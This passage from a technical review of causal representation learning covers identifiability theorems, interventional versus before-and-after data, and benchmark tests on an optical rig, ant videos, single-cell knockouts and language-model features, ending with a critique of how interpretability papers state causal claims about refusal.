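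Even if interventions inside a time series count as level 2, that label does not determine which theorem applies. Separate snapshots taken after interventions are also level 2 data, but they require different premises. For snapshots with unrestricted mechanisms and mixing, the theorem of von Kügelgen and colleagues uses two perfect interventions on each variable. CITRIS can use soft interventions with known targets because it assumes lagged effects and can hold the previous state fixed.

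An intervention also leaves different things unchanged in the two kinds of data. Suppose someone puts the ball at a new random height with variance 1 at every step. The variance of the paddle's height falls from about 6.0 to 1.7, because the paddle follows the ball. A method that compares overall distributions, as some methods for snapshots do, would find that both variables had changed. A learner must condition on the previous state to see that the paddle's mechanism has not changed.

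### Pairs from before and after a change

The term "counterfactual" causes a different problem, because authors often use it for pairs of observations from before and after a change. Von Kügelgen and colleagues, for instance, use "counterfactual pairs" for pairs that come from data augmentation, the automatic alteration of existing images.

Brehmer and colleagues prove what a learner can recover from pairs whose intervention targets are unlabelled. In their model, a pair arises as follows:

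1. Draw all the noise terms, compute the hidden variables and render a picture.
2. Choose one variable at random as the target, or choose none.
3. Give the target a new random value that does not depend on its causes. Keep the noise terms of all the other variables.
4. Recompute the variables downstream of the target and render another picture.

For example, let z₁ = e₁ and z₂ = z₁ + e₂, with e₁ = 1 and e₂ = 0.5, so that the system starts at (1, 1.5). Setting z₂ to 3 moves it to (1, 3). Setting z₁ to −1 instead moves it to (−1, −0.5), which changes both variables but leaves z₂ − z₁ at 0.5 because the noise e₂ is the same.

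The theorem assumes that the hidden variables are real numbers, the graph has no loops, and the distribution is faithful. Each variable must be a smooth invertible function of its noise when its causes are held constant, and the mixing must also be smooth and invertible. The data must include pairs with a perfect intervention on each variable and pairs without an intervention. The pairs then determine the complete causal graph and the variables, up to the variables' order and scale.

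The idea of the proof can be shown with two hidden variables, which give each pair of pictures four coordinates. Every intervention on z₂ leaves z₁ the same in both pictures, and every intervention on z₁ leaves z₂ − z₁ the same. Each condition defines a surface in the four-dimensional space, and a pair lies on both surfaces with probability zero. The learner can therefore group the pairs by target without labels, and any rival description must give the same grouping. Because the interventions are perfect, the target's new value is independent of the earlier state in both descriptions. For real-valued variables, this is possible only if the rival description's version of the target is a function of the true target alone.

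This last step can fail for other kinds of variable. Suppose z₁ and z₂ are the angles of two dials, z₂ = z₁ + e₂, and interventions turn one dial to a uniformly random angle. A learner could store z₁ and d = z₂ − z₁ instead. An intervention on z₁ leaves d unchanged. An intervention on z₂ makes d uniformly random whatever z₁ is, because a uniformly random angle stays uniformly random when shifted. The description with z₁ and d has no arrow, but it produces exactly the same pairs as the true one.

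Soft interventions cause a similar ambiguity even when the variables are real numbers, because a learner could store z₂ + z₁ in place of z₂. Brehmer and colleagues call the need for perfect interventions "arguably the biggest mismatch" between their assumptions and many real systems.

They tested the approach on images of a simulated robot arm that touches lights connected in a circuit. A light is more likely to be on if the arm presses its button or if the lights that feed it are on. An intervention changes only the noise term of its target, so their model stores the noise terms and computes the causal variables from them. It scored 0.97 for disentanglement, where 1 is perfect, and recovered the correct graph. A comparison model that assumed independent variables inferred the targets equally well but scored only 0.34, and its graph had five errors. Finding the target of each intervention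 is therefore not enough to find the variables. In simpler simulations, the method was reliable for up to about ten variables. It had difficulty when the lights could only be on or off, a case the theorem doesn't cover.

### Whether the pairs are counterfactual

A counterfactual outcome is usually one that did not happen, so nobody can observe it. But the arm was in one position and then in another, and the camera recorded both. Yao and colleagues therefore call "counterfactual" an improper name for this setting, and add that it makes the data sound harder to obtain than they may be.

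The pair of pictures resembles a counterfactual comparison only because the other noise terms are assumed to stay the same between them. Under that assumption, the later picture shows what the earlier one would have shown if the intervention had already taken place. In a model of a single moment, the joint distribution of the two pictures is then level 3 information, but in a model with a variable for each step it is level 2, because both pictures come from one process with one intervention.

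| Data | Model of a single moment | Model with a variable for each step |
|---|---|---|
| Separate snapshots, each after an intervention | Level 2 | Level 2 |
| Before-and-after pairs that share noise | Level 3 | Level 2 |
| Interventions inside a running series | No exact fit | Level 2, given the previous state |

The assumption is plausible when someone switches on a lamp in an otherwise still room, but not when a ball is rolling. Brehmer and colleagues themselves doubt that real sequences satisfy it exactly. If the untouched variables move even slightly between pictures, the pairs no longer lie on thin surfaces and the learner cannot sort them by exact equality. Methods for time series instead require the distribution of an untouched variable, given the previous state, to stay the same.

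### Finding variables through what stays the same

Yao and colleagues propose comparing methods by their invariances, meaning the properties of the hidden variables that stay the same across groups of data. Using these invariances requires knowing which groups share a property.

| Groups of data | What stays the same |
|---|---|
| Pictures from before and after a change | The exact values of the unaffected variables |
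| Passive data and data from an intervention on one variable | The distribution of the variables that are neither the target nor downstream of it |
| Time steps with and without an intervention | The distribution of the untouched variables, given the previous state |
| Several prediction tasks on the same pictures | The variables on which all the tasks depend |

The prediction tasks involve no intervention at all.

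Yao and colleagues' theorem concerns an encoder, the function that converts a recording into learned numbers. If some of these numbers have the shared property in every group and together contain all the information about the unchanged variables, they recover those variables as a block. Overlapping blocks can isolate single variables. For example, if z₁ and z₂ are unchanged in one comparison and z₂ and z₃ in another, the learner can separate z₂ from z₁ and z₃. Yao and colleagues count 30 earlier identifiability results as special cases.

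To exclude false matches, the theorem also assumes that any function that depends on a variable outside the block lacks the shared property. The paper argues that this assumption corresponds to the common requirement that an intervention change the slope of the target's log density almost everywhere. But the assumption is stronger, and it can fail for an ordinary intervention that meets that requirement. Suppose an intervention moves the mean of a Gaussian variable z₂ from 0 to 1 and leaves its variance at 1. The slope changes by 1 everywhere, but (z₂ − 0.5)² has the same distribution before and after, so the assumption fails. This function still could not be mistaken for an unchanged variable z₁, since it contains no information about z₁.

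The premise matters more for one of their new results. They derive that, with unrestricted mechanisms and mixing, one soft intervention on each variable identifies every variable up to order and scale, if the learner knows the causal order of the targets. This does not contradict the earlier chain example, where soft interventions could not distinguish z₂ from z₂ + z₁, because the chain violates the premise. An intervention on z₁ leaves the distribution of z₂ given z₁ unchanged, and also that of z₂ + z₁ given z₁. The new result therefore does not resolve the ambiguity in the chain.

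Yao and colleagues note that their theory does not cover some work, such as that of Lachapelle and colleagues, which selects the sparsest description. Other proofs, in the tradition of nonlinear ICA with auxiliary variables, rely on how much the distributions differ rather than on what they share.

### A change with no causal meaning

Yao and colleagues tested whether the change between groups has to be a real intervention by constructing a change that is not one, which they call a "nintervention". In the chain z₁ → z₂ → z₃, they replace z₂ with an unrelated random number, but z₃ still depends on the old value of z₂, which no longer appears in the data. No intervention on z₂ could have this effect, because z₃ would respond to the new value.

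In the simulation, z₂ is normally about 0.2, and z₃ equals z₂ plus 3 plus noise. Actually setting z₂ to 4 would raise the average of z₃ from about 3.2 to 7, but after the nintervention it stays at 3.2.

An autoencoder received 200,000 samples of the three variables after a neural network had mixed them. It learned to reconstruct the data while keeping the distribution of two of its three learned numbers the same in the ordinary and the altered data. Yao and colleagues then tried to predict each true variable from those two numbers. Averaged over three versions of the change, R² was 0.86 for z₁, 0.87 for z₃ and 0.07 for z₂. The autoencoder had separated the two unchanged variables from the changed one, as their theorem predicts.

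A real intervention on z₂ would have isolated a smaller block, because only z₁ would have kept its distribution. The causally meaningless change is therefore more informative about z₃ for this purpose.

The experiment is small, and z₁ has almost no effect on z₂. The coefficient is 0.02, which gives the two variables a correlation of about 0.03. The learner also recovers z₁ and z₃ only as a block, so the experiment does not show that it could tell them apart. But the experiment supports the narrower claim that a method designed for interventional data can separate variables without any intervention.

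Causal assumptions can still be useful for finding variables. In the simulation, the researchers chose which distributions would stay the same, but with a real system, we need a reason to expect an invariance. One such reason is the assumption that an intervention changes one mechanism and leaves the others intact. Knowledge of how the data were collected can provide others, and the same researchers rely on it in a study of ant behaviour described in the next section.

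### What the arrows still require

Suppose a learner mistakes the nintervention for a real intervention on z₂. Since z₃ does not respond, the learner will wrongly conclude that z₂ has no effect on z₃. An invariance that helps a learner find the variables can therefore mislead it about the arrows between them.

Yao and colleagues draw this distinction themselves. They state that, even when the learner has recovered each variable separately, finding the graph generally requires either interventions or assumptions about the form of the mechanisms. As an example of such a form, they use the post-nonlinear model,

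z_i = γ_i(m_i(parents of z_i) + noise),

where γ_i is smooth and invertible. This form suits hidden variables because it survives an unknown change of scale. If z₂ = z₁ + noise and the learner has stored y = exp(z₂), the noise no longer enters by simple addition, but y = exp(z₁ + noise) still has the post-nonlinear form. Methods for measured variables that assume this form can then look for the arrows.

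Predicting the effect of a new intervention requires knowing the causal arrows between variables as well as the variables themselves. Some existing methods can predict new combinations of interventions whose targets appeared in training, but interventions on variables that the training data never isolated are harder to predict. If z₁ belongs to an unchanged block but z₂ does not, the learner may store z₂ − z₁ in place of z₂, so no stored number corresponds to z₂ alone. The first version of the paper, from September 2024, called generalising to such variables "fundamentally impossible", which the published version changed to "fundamentally challenging". Both versions allow an exception when the remaining variables are independent of the unchanged ones and the encoder loses no information.

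### What the levels still classify

Once a learner has recovered hidden variables, the Causal Hierarchy Theorem applies to them as it does to measured ones, so any claim about the effects of intervening on them still needs level 2 data or causal assumptions. The levels also remain the clearest way to state a question, such as how the paddle will respond if we move the ball, or whether it would have hit the ball if nobody had interfered.

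Pearl's levels do not rank data by how well a learner can recover the hidden variables. TDRL recovers them from passive recordings alone when the transitions vary enough. In the example with the two dials, before-and-after pairs do not determine them, even though such pairs are usually assigned to the highest level. To choose a theorem, a researcher needs to know what changes between the groups of data and what stays the same, whether the interventions cut each target off from its causes, and whether the record identifies the targets.

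## Tests on physical systems, biological data and language models

Researchers who prove an identifiability theorem usually test their method on simulated data that satisfies the theorem's premises. Scoring a learned variable requires knowing the true one, which they choose themselves in a simulation. Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025) point out in *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System* that such tests support the theory but give little idea of how a method would perform on real data. In tests on real recordings, the true variables are usually unknown, as they were when Hyvärinen and Morioka applied time-contrastive learning to brain recordings.

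A more informative test needs a real system whose hidden variables researchers have set or measured, and a reliable record of any interventions. Such a test can show whether a theorem's premises hold in that system and whether the algorithm finds the answer that, according to the theorem, the data determine. A low score alone does not show whether the premises or the algorithm failed.

### An optical experiment

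Gamella and colleagues used a light tunnel, a long box with a coloured light source at one end and a camera behind two rotating polarising filters. A computer sets the five true hidden variables, which are the brightness of the red, green and blue lights and the angles of the two filters. Besides the camera images, the tunnel records the current drawn by the light source, the light intensity at several points and the measured angles of the filters.

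The mixing function is simple by the standards of this field. Pixel values rise roughly in proportion to the brightness of the lights, except where the image is overexposed. The filters scale the light by a factor proportional to

cos²(θ₁ − θ₂) + β₀,

where θ₁ and θ₂ are their angles and β₀ accounts for light that leaks through even when the filters are at right angles. Angles of 0° and 60° therefore dim the light exactly as much as angles of 30° and 90°. But reflections off the frames of the filters form a halo at the edge of the image, which reveals each angle separately. Different settings thus produce different images, as most theorems require. To check this, the researchers trained a small network on images labelled with the correct settings. On new images it predicted the settings with an R² of 0.98 in one data set and 0.91 in another.

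The images are real, but a program determines the causal relations among the settings. The experiment therefore tests the algorithms and the assumptions about the mixing function, but not those about the hidden mechanisms.

Gamella and colleagues also built a simulator to help locate failures. It turns the same five settings into noise-free images and sensor readings. If a method works on the simulator but not on the tunnel, the real mixing function is the likely cause. They tested one method from each of three families, and the table gives the results for two.

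| Method and score | Ideal | Light tunnel | Simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive method: mean correlation coefficient | 1 | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| Contrastive method: arrow errors | 0 | 7.6 | 2.0 |
| CITRIS: average R² for a block's own variable | 1 | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| CITRIS: highest R² for a wrong variable | 0 | 0.62 | 0.64 |

The contrastive method, by Simon Buchholz and others, compares passive data with data from an intervention on each hidden variable. It assumes linear mechanisms with Gaussian noise, and a mixing function without noise. The researchers chose the settings to match the assumptions about the mechanisms and collected 10,000 passive images and 10,000 for each of five interventions. The method did fairly well on the simulator. On the real images it failed to recover the variables, and five training runs produced very different graphs. (A reversed arrow counts as two errors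 here.)

The main difference between the two data sets is noise. The lights flicker 2,000 times a second, the sensors add noise, and the filters change the relative strength of the flicker and the sensor noise. An extension of the method's theorem allows noise that is simply added to the image, but the tunnel's noise does not have that form, so it violates a premise of the theorem. The result suggests that the method is sensitive to this violation. Gamella and colleagues suggest that noise may make the interventions harder for the method to detect.

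CITRIS, which had separated the variables of rendered scenes almost perfectly, failed on both versions. The data were a series of 100,000 steps in which, for example, the green light's brightness moved towards the red light's previous brightness. At 70% of the steps, the program set one variable to a random value and recorded which one. Noise in the images cannot alone explain the failure, because CITRIS allows for noise and also failed without it. The researchers used the CITRIS-VAE version and tried training it for longer, fixing which learned numbers belonged to which variable, and matching the number of learned numbers to the number of true ones, but none of these changes helped. They left out a score that the original experiments used to select models, because computing it requires the true variables. The experiment mainly tests the algorithm, and it remains unclear exactly why CITRIS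 failed.

The remaining method, by Dingling Yao, Danru Xu and others, compares different kinds of measurement, or views, of the same moment. It is supposed to recover, as a block, the hidden variables that two views share. It recovered the three colours from the images and the light readings, although different colours can give similar light readings, which violates one of the method's assumptions. It failed to recover a filter's angle from the images and the angle sensor, which measures the angle almost exactly. The network for the sensor readings had learned the angle, but the network for the images had not. When the researchers trained the image network with the correct angles as labels, its R² was 0.99, so it could extract them. The method's scores on the simulator were similar, which again suggests a problem with training.

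Failures on this apparatus are more informative than successes would be, because a method that works on a simple optical system may still fail on a complicated one. But the study covers only three methods, and Gamella and colleagues favoured those with available code. They searched over training settings, reproduced the original simulated experiments and consulted some of the methods' developers, but could not rule out that other network designs or more data would have helped. After discussions with Francesco Locatello and others, they corrected the paper to clarify that different settings do produce different images and to fix a statement about the multiview method's score.

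### Ant behaviour

A learned representation can also be judged by whether it helps to answer a causal question with a known answer. Riccardo Cadei and others made such a test possible with ISTAnt, a set of recordings from a randomised trial on ants. *The Third Pillar of Causal Analysis?* (2025) describes the data set as 44 videos, each showing three ants. The question is whether exposure to a chemical changes how much the ants groom one another. Because exposure was randomised, a researcher could answer it by comparing grooming in the treated and untreated groups if every video were labelled, but in practice people label only some of them.

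The usual solution is to train a classifier on the labelled frames, using features from an existing image network, and use it to label the rest. Even a fairly accurate classifier can distort the estimated effect. Suppose treated ants groom 30% of the time and untreated ants 20%, a true effect of 10 percentage points. A classifier that overestimates grooming by 5 points in both groups leaves the effect unchanged. If it overestimates by 5 points in treated ants and underestimates by 5 points in untreated ants, the estimated effect is 20 points, a relative bias of 100%.

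Yao and colleagues, whose invariance principle the previous section described, required the classifier to make similar errors in every video. They minimised

λ × (variance of the errors across videos) + (sum of the errors),

where λ sets the strength of the requirement. For example, errors of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4 on three videos have the same sum as errors of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2. With λ = 0 the two classifiers are equally good, but with λ = 100 the first has a total of 2.6 and the second 0.6. A classifier that relies on the lighting in one video is likely to make uneven errors, so this penalty discourages it.

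They tried values of λ from 0 to 10,000, with 20 training runs for each. When the labelled frames came from a subset of the videos, the average relative bias fell from 100% at λ = 0 to 20% at λ = 100. Stronger penalties eventually worsened both bias and accuracy, because equalizing the classifier's errors discarded useful information. A user therefore has to choose λ without knowing the true effect. The bias estimated on a small labelled validation set was a reasonable but imperfect guide.

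The study supports the practical value of the assumed invariance, but it does not test whether the method recovered the hidden variables, since nobody knows what those are for the ants. Equal accuracy also does not guarantee an unbiased estimate of the effect. In the example above, the classifier could make the same number of mistakes in both groups and still double the estimated effect. Yao and colleagues report that the researchers who collected the data found existing multiview and interventional methods unsuitable because the methods' assumptions did not match the experiment.

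### Responses of single cells

Cell biologists often know which intervention they made, such as disabling a chosen gene, and can measure the activity of thousands of other genes, but the processes that connect the genes remain hidden. *Learning Latent Dynamical Causal Processes for Single-Cell Perturbation Prediction* introduces CITE-VAE, a variational autoencoder for such data. It separates the hidden variables that respond to perturbations from those that perturbations do not affect. Effects are lagged, and each perturbation can change the mean and variance of the noise in the responsive variables.

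The theorem recovers the responsive variables up to order, scale and zero point, and the other block up to an invertible linear mixture and a shift. Its premises include the following:

- For *d* responsive variables, there are 2*d* perturbations, besides a reference condition, that change the noise in linearly independent ways.
- For each responsive variable, some perturbation removes the influence of its causes.
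- The learned version of the unaffected block is exactly the same for two cells that differ only in their responsive variables.

In the simulated test, the hidden variables were properties of a rendered scene, such as an object's position and colour, and had 11 dimensions in total. Each intervention lasted for a whole sequence. The R² for predicting the true variables from the learned ones was 0.96 for the responsive variables and close to 1 for the rest. These scores show that, in a system built to match the theory, the representation contained the information needed to recover the true variables. They are weaker evidence that it separated the variables, because a flexible enough predictor can also recover them from an invertible mixture.

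The biological test used human stem cells developing into other cell types. The data cover 23 single-gene knockouts at four time points. The researchers repeatedly left out one knockout, trained on the other 22 and predicted the response to the missing one. The table compares CITE-VAE with five of the nine other methods. The last two columns show how well each method picked out strongly affected genes, where 1 is a perfect score.

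| Method | Error over all genes (RMSE) | Correlation of predicted and measured changes | AUC-ROC | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CITE-VAE | 0.086 | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.62 |
| SAMS-VAE | 0.182 | 0.62 | 0.94 | 0.53 |
| UCE | 0.056 | 0.51 | 0.93 | 0.10 |
| scGPT | 0.086 | 0.52 | 0.92 | 0.09 |
| Elastic net | 0.105 | Not informative | 0.93 | 0.63 |
| RENGE | 0.857 | Not informative | 0.59 | 0.97 |

CITE-VAE was the best method only at predicting changes in gene activity, although the abstract makes a broader claim of improved generalisation. This is still useful, since predicting changes is much of the purpose of such a model. No other method did consistently well across these measures, but elastic net, a simple linear method, identified affected genes about as well as CITE-VAE.

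This tests the algorithm's predictions, not its recovery of hidden variables, and the data do not meet all the theorem's premises. The theorem uses the distribution of a cell's next state given its previous one, but measuring a cell destroys it, so no cell can be measured twice. Suppose half of the cells are in state 0 and half in state 1 on both Monday and Tuesday. The measurements would be the same whether every cell kept its state or every cell switched. CITE-VAE matches cells from different times into artificial pairs, so its results depend on the matching rule. The theorem also covers at most 11 responsive variables here, because there are only 22 knockouts, with unperturbed cells as the reference.

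### Relations between features in a language model

A large language model is much easier to measure and manipulate than a cell. It processes text as a series of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and each layer of the network produces a list of numbers, called activations, for each token. The activations of one layer therefore form a time series. Researchers can record every activation, change any of them and run the same text again.

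Individual activations are usually hard to interpret. A common tool for the purpose is the sparse autoencoder, which rewrites the activations as a larger set of features of which only a few are active at once. One feature might respond to names of months, for instance. Ordinary sparse autoencoders do not describe how features relate to one another. Song, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Interpretability with Identifiable Temporal-Instantaneous Representation*, add such relations with a linear model:

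x(t) = A z(t)
z(t) = B₁ z(t−1) + … + B_L z(t−L) + M z(t) + e(t)

Here x(t) contains the activations at token *t*, z(t) contains the features, and e(t) is independent noise. The matrices B₁ to B_L contain the lagged effects, and M contains the within-step effects. In training, the method reconstructs the activations from the features, subtracts the part of each feature that the lagged and within-step terms predict, and encourages the remainder to follow independent Laplace distributions. It also penalises the sizes of the entries in the B matrices and M, which favours causal graphs with few arrows.

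The linear form makes the method fast. In simulations with 128 to 1,024 dimensions, using data that fit its model, its mean correlation coefficient stayed at about 0.9. IDOL ran out of memory above 200 dimensions, and iCITRIS could not handle more than 16.

The earlier version of the paper relied on the theorem behind IDOL. In the final version, Song and colleagues explain that the requirement of sufficiently varied transitions cannot hold in their linear setting, so they instead assume that at most one noise term is Gaussian. Under some further conditions, the recording then determines the noise terms up to order and sign, but the features only up to an arbitrary invertible linear mixture.

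To separate the features, they require each feature either to affect no other feature within the step or to affect at least one that no other feature affects. Among the descriptions that meet this condition, they choose the one with the fewest within-step arrows. This does not solve the problem of telling an arrow from a mixture. In the earlier example, where z₁ affects y within the step with weight c, the true system meets the condition. But storing v = y − c z₁ instead of y replaces that arrow with a lagged one of weight 0.5c, which leaves no within-step arrows, so the rule selects the wrong variable. The proof considers cancellation between columns of M, but a change of variables acts on the columns of I − M, where I is the identity matrix, and there the arrow can cancel. Choosing the fewest lagged arrows would give the right answer in this example. However, the training penalty adds up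 the sizes of both kinds of arrow, and it is lower for v because 0.5c is smaller than c.

Song and colleagues also looked for relations they expected to find in real text. American appeal rulings, for example, often contain "appeals" near the beginning and "affirmed" near the end. The researchers scored each relation by dividing the weight of the arrow between the two matching features by the standard deviation of all the weights. Their method scored 20.0 for legal text, 8.6 for XML code and 2.7 for emails. A regression on the features of an ordinary sparse autoencoder scored below 1 on all three. Part of the difference may come from the penalty on arrows, which shrinks most weights towards zero and so raises the scores of the rest.

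They also trained the method on 50 million tokens processed by Pythia-160m, a small language model. It did about as well as ordinary sparse autoencoders on standard tests of feature quality, but these tests do not measure relations between features. One lagged arrow ran from adjectives of nationality to the nouns that follow them, with a weight of 0.81. A within-step arrow ran from a feature for months to one for full dates, with a weight of only 0.02. The main examples use 3,072 features for a layer with 768 activations, but the theorem allows no more features than activations.

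These arrows describe regularities, but they do not show that one feature causes another inside the network. Each layer of Pythia computes its activations from the layer below, at the same token and earlier ones. Altering the "appeals" feature in one layer while the model read a fixed text would not change the "affirmed" feature at a later token in that layer. The text and the lower layers are common causes of both features. The altered feature could affect later tokens in the same layer only if the model were writing the text and the change led it to choose different words. The within-step arrows do not show causation either, because the layer below produces both features.

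### Pearl's levels and claims about language models

In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue that much research on the inner workings of language models draws conclusions at a higher level of Pearl's hierarchy than its evidence supports. Their main example is a model's refusal to answer harmful requests.

| Level | Evidence | Supported claim | Unsupported claim |
|---|---|---|---|
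| 1 | Activations in one layer predict whether the model refuses | Refusal can be predicted from this layer | This layer computes refusal |
| 2 | Replacing those activations changes how often it refuses | Changing them affects refusal under the tested conditions | This is the only mechanism, or it works for new kinds of prompt |
| 3 | For one harmful prompt that the model answered, a particular change would have made it refuse | The change would have worked in this case | It would work for other prompts |

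An inference from level 1 to level 2 fails if an earlier layer detects harmful requests and sends the result along two paths, one to the activations under study and one to the output. The activations then predict refusal perfectly, but changing them has no effect on refusal.

Even a successful intervention can mislead. Suppose that a model refuses if either of two internal signals, P or Q, is on, and that harmful requests turn on both. Turning on P during a harmless request makes the model refuse, so P is sufficient for refusal. But if P is turned off during a harmful request, the model still refuses because Q is on. A researcher who ran only the first experiment might wrongly conclude that P is the only refusal mechanism.

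In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues compared the level of Pearl's hierarchy that each method reached with the level that the claim's wording suggested. Roughly half of the claims could be read as stronger than the evidence. Because the study examined wording, it does not show that the findings were wrong. The estimate also depends on how the annotators interpreted verbs such as "encodes", which some researchers use without a causal meaning.

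The argument is less convincing at the boundary between levels 2 and 3. A researcher can run a language model twice on the same prompt and change one activation the second time, whereas the same patient cannot be both treated and left untreated. If any random choices are held fixed, the second run shows what the model would have done on that prompt with the changed activation. The network's known equations supply the structural causal model. Joshi and colleagues themselves say it is an open question when such experiments coincide with counterfactual reasoning.

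Concepts such as honesty or refusal pose a harder problem, because nobody has established which change to the activations changes only that concept. Joshi and colleagues call this an identification gap and treat it separately from the mismatch between levels. If sentiment and topic always change together in the data, a method may recover a mixture of the two. They discuss a method that learns from pairs of texts differing in several unlabelled concepts. Its theorem guarantees separate variables only if the concepts vary separately. Rerunning the network on the same prompt does not remove this ambiguity, because an experimenter who adds the mixture to the activations changes both concepts at once.

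Some researchers argue that methods should be judged by their success on practical tasks, whether or not the learned variables match the true causal ones. Joshi and colleagues accept that this may be enough for exploration, but note that classifiers built on sparse autoencoder features have failed when the type of text changed. They argue that an identifiability theorem can help predict such failures because it specifies which concepts must vary independently in the training data. To use the theorem this way, researchers must check that its premises hold for the model in question.
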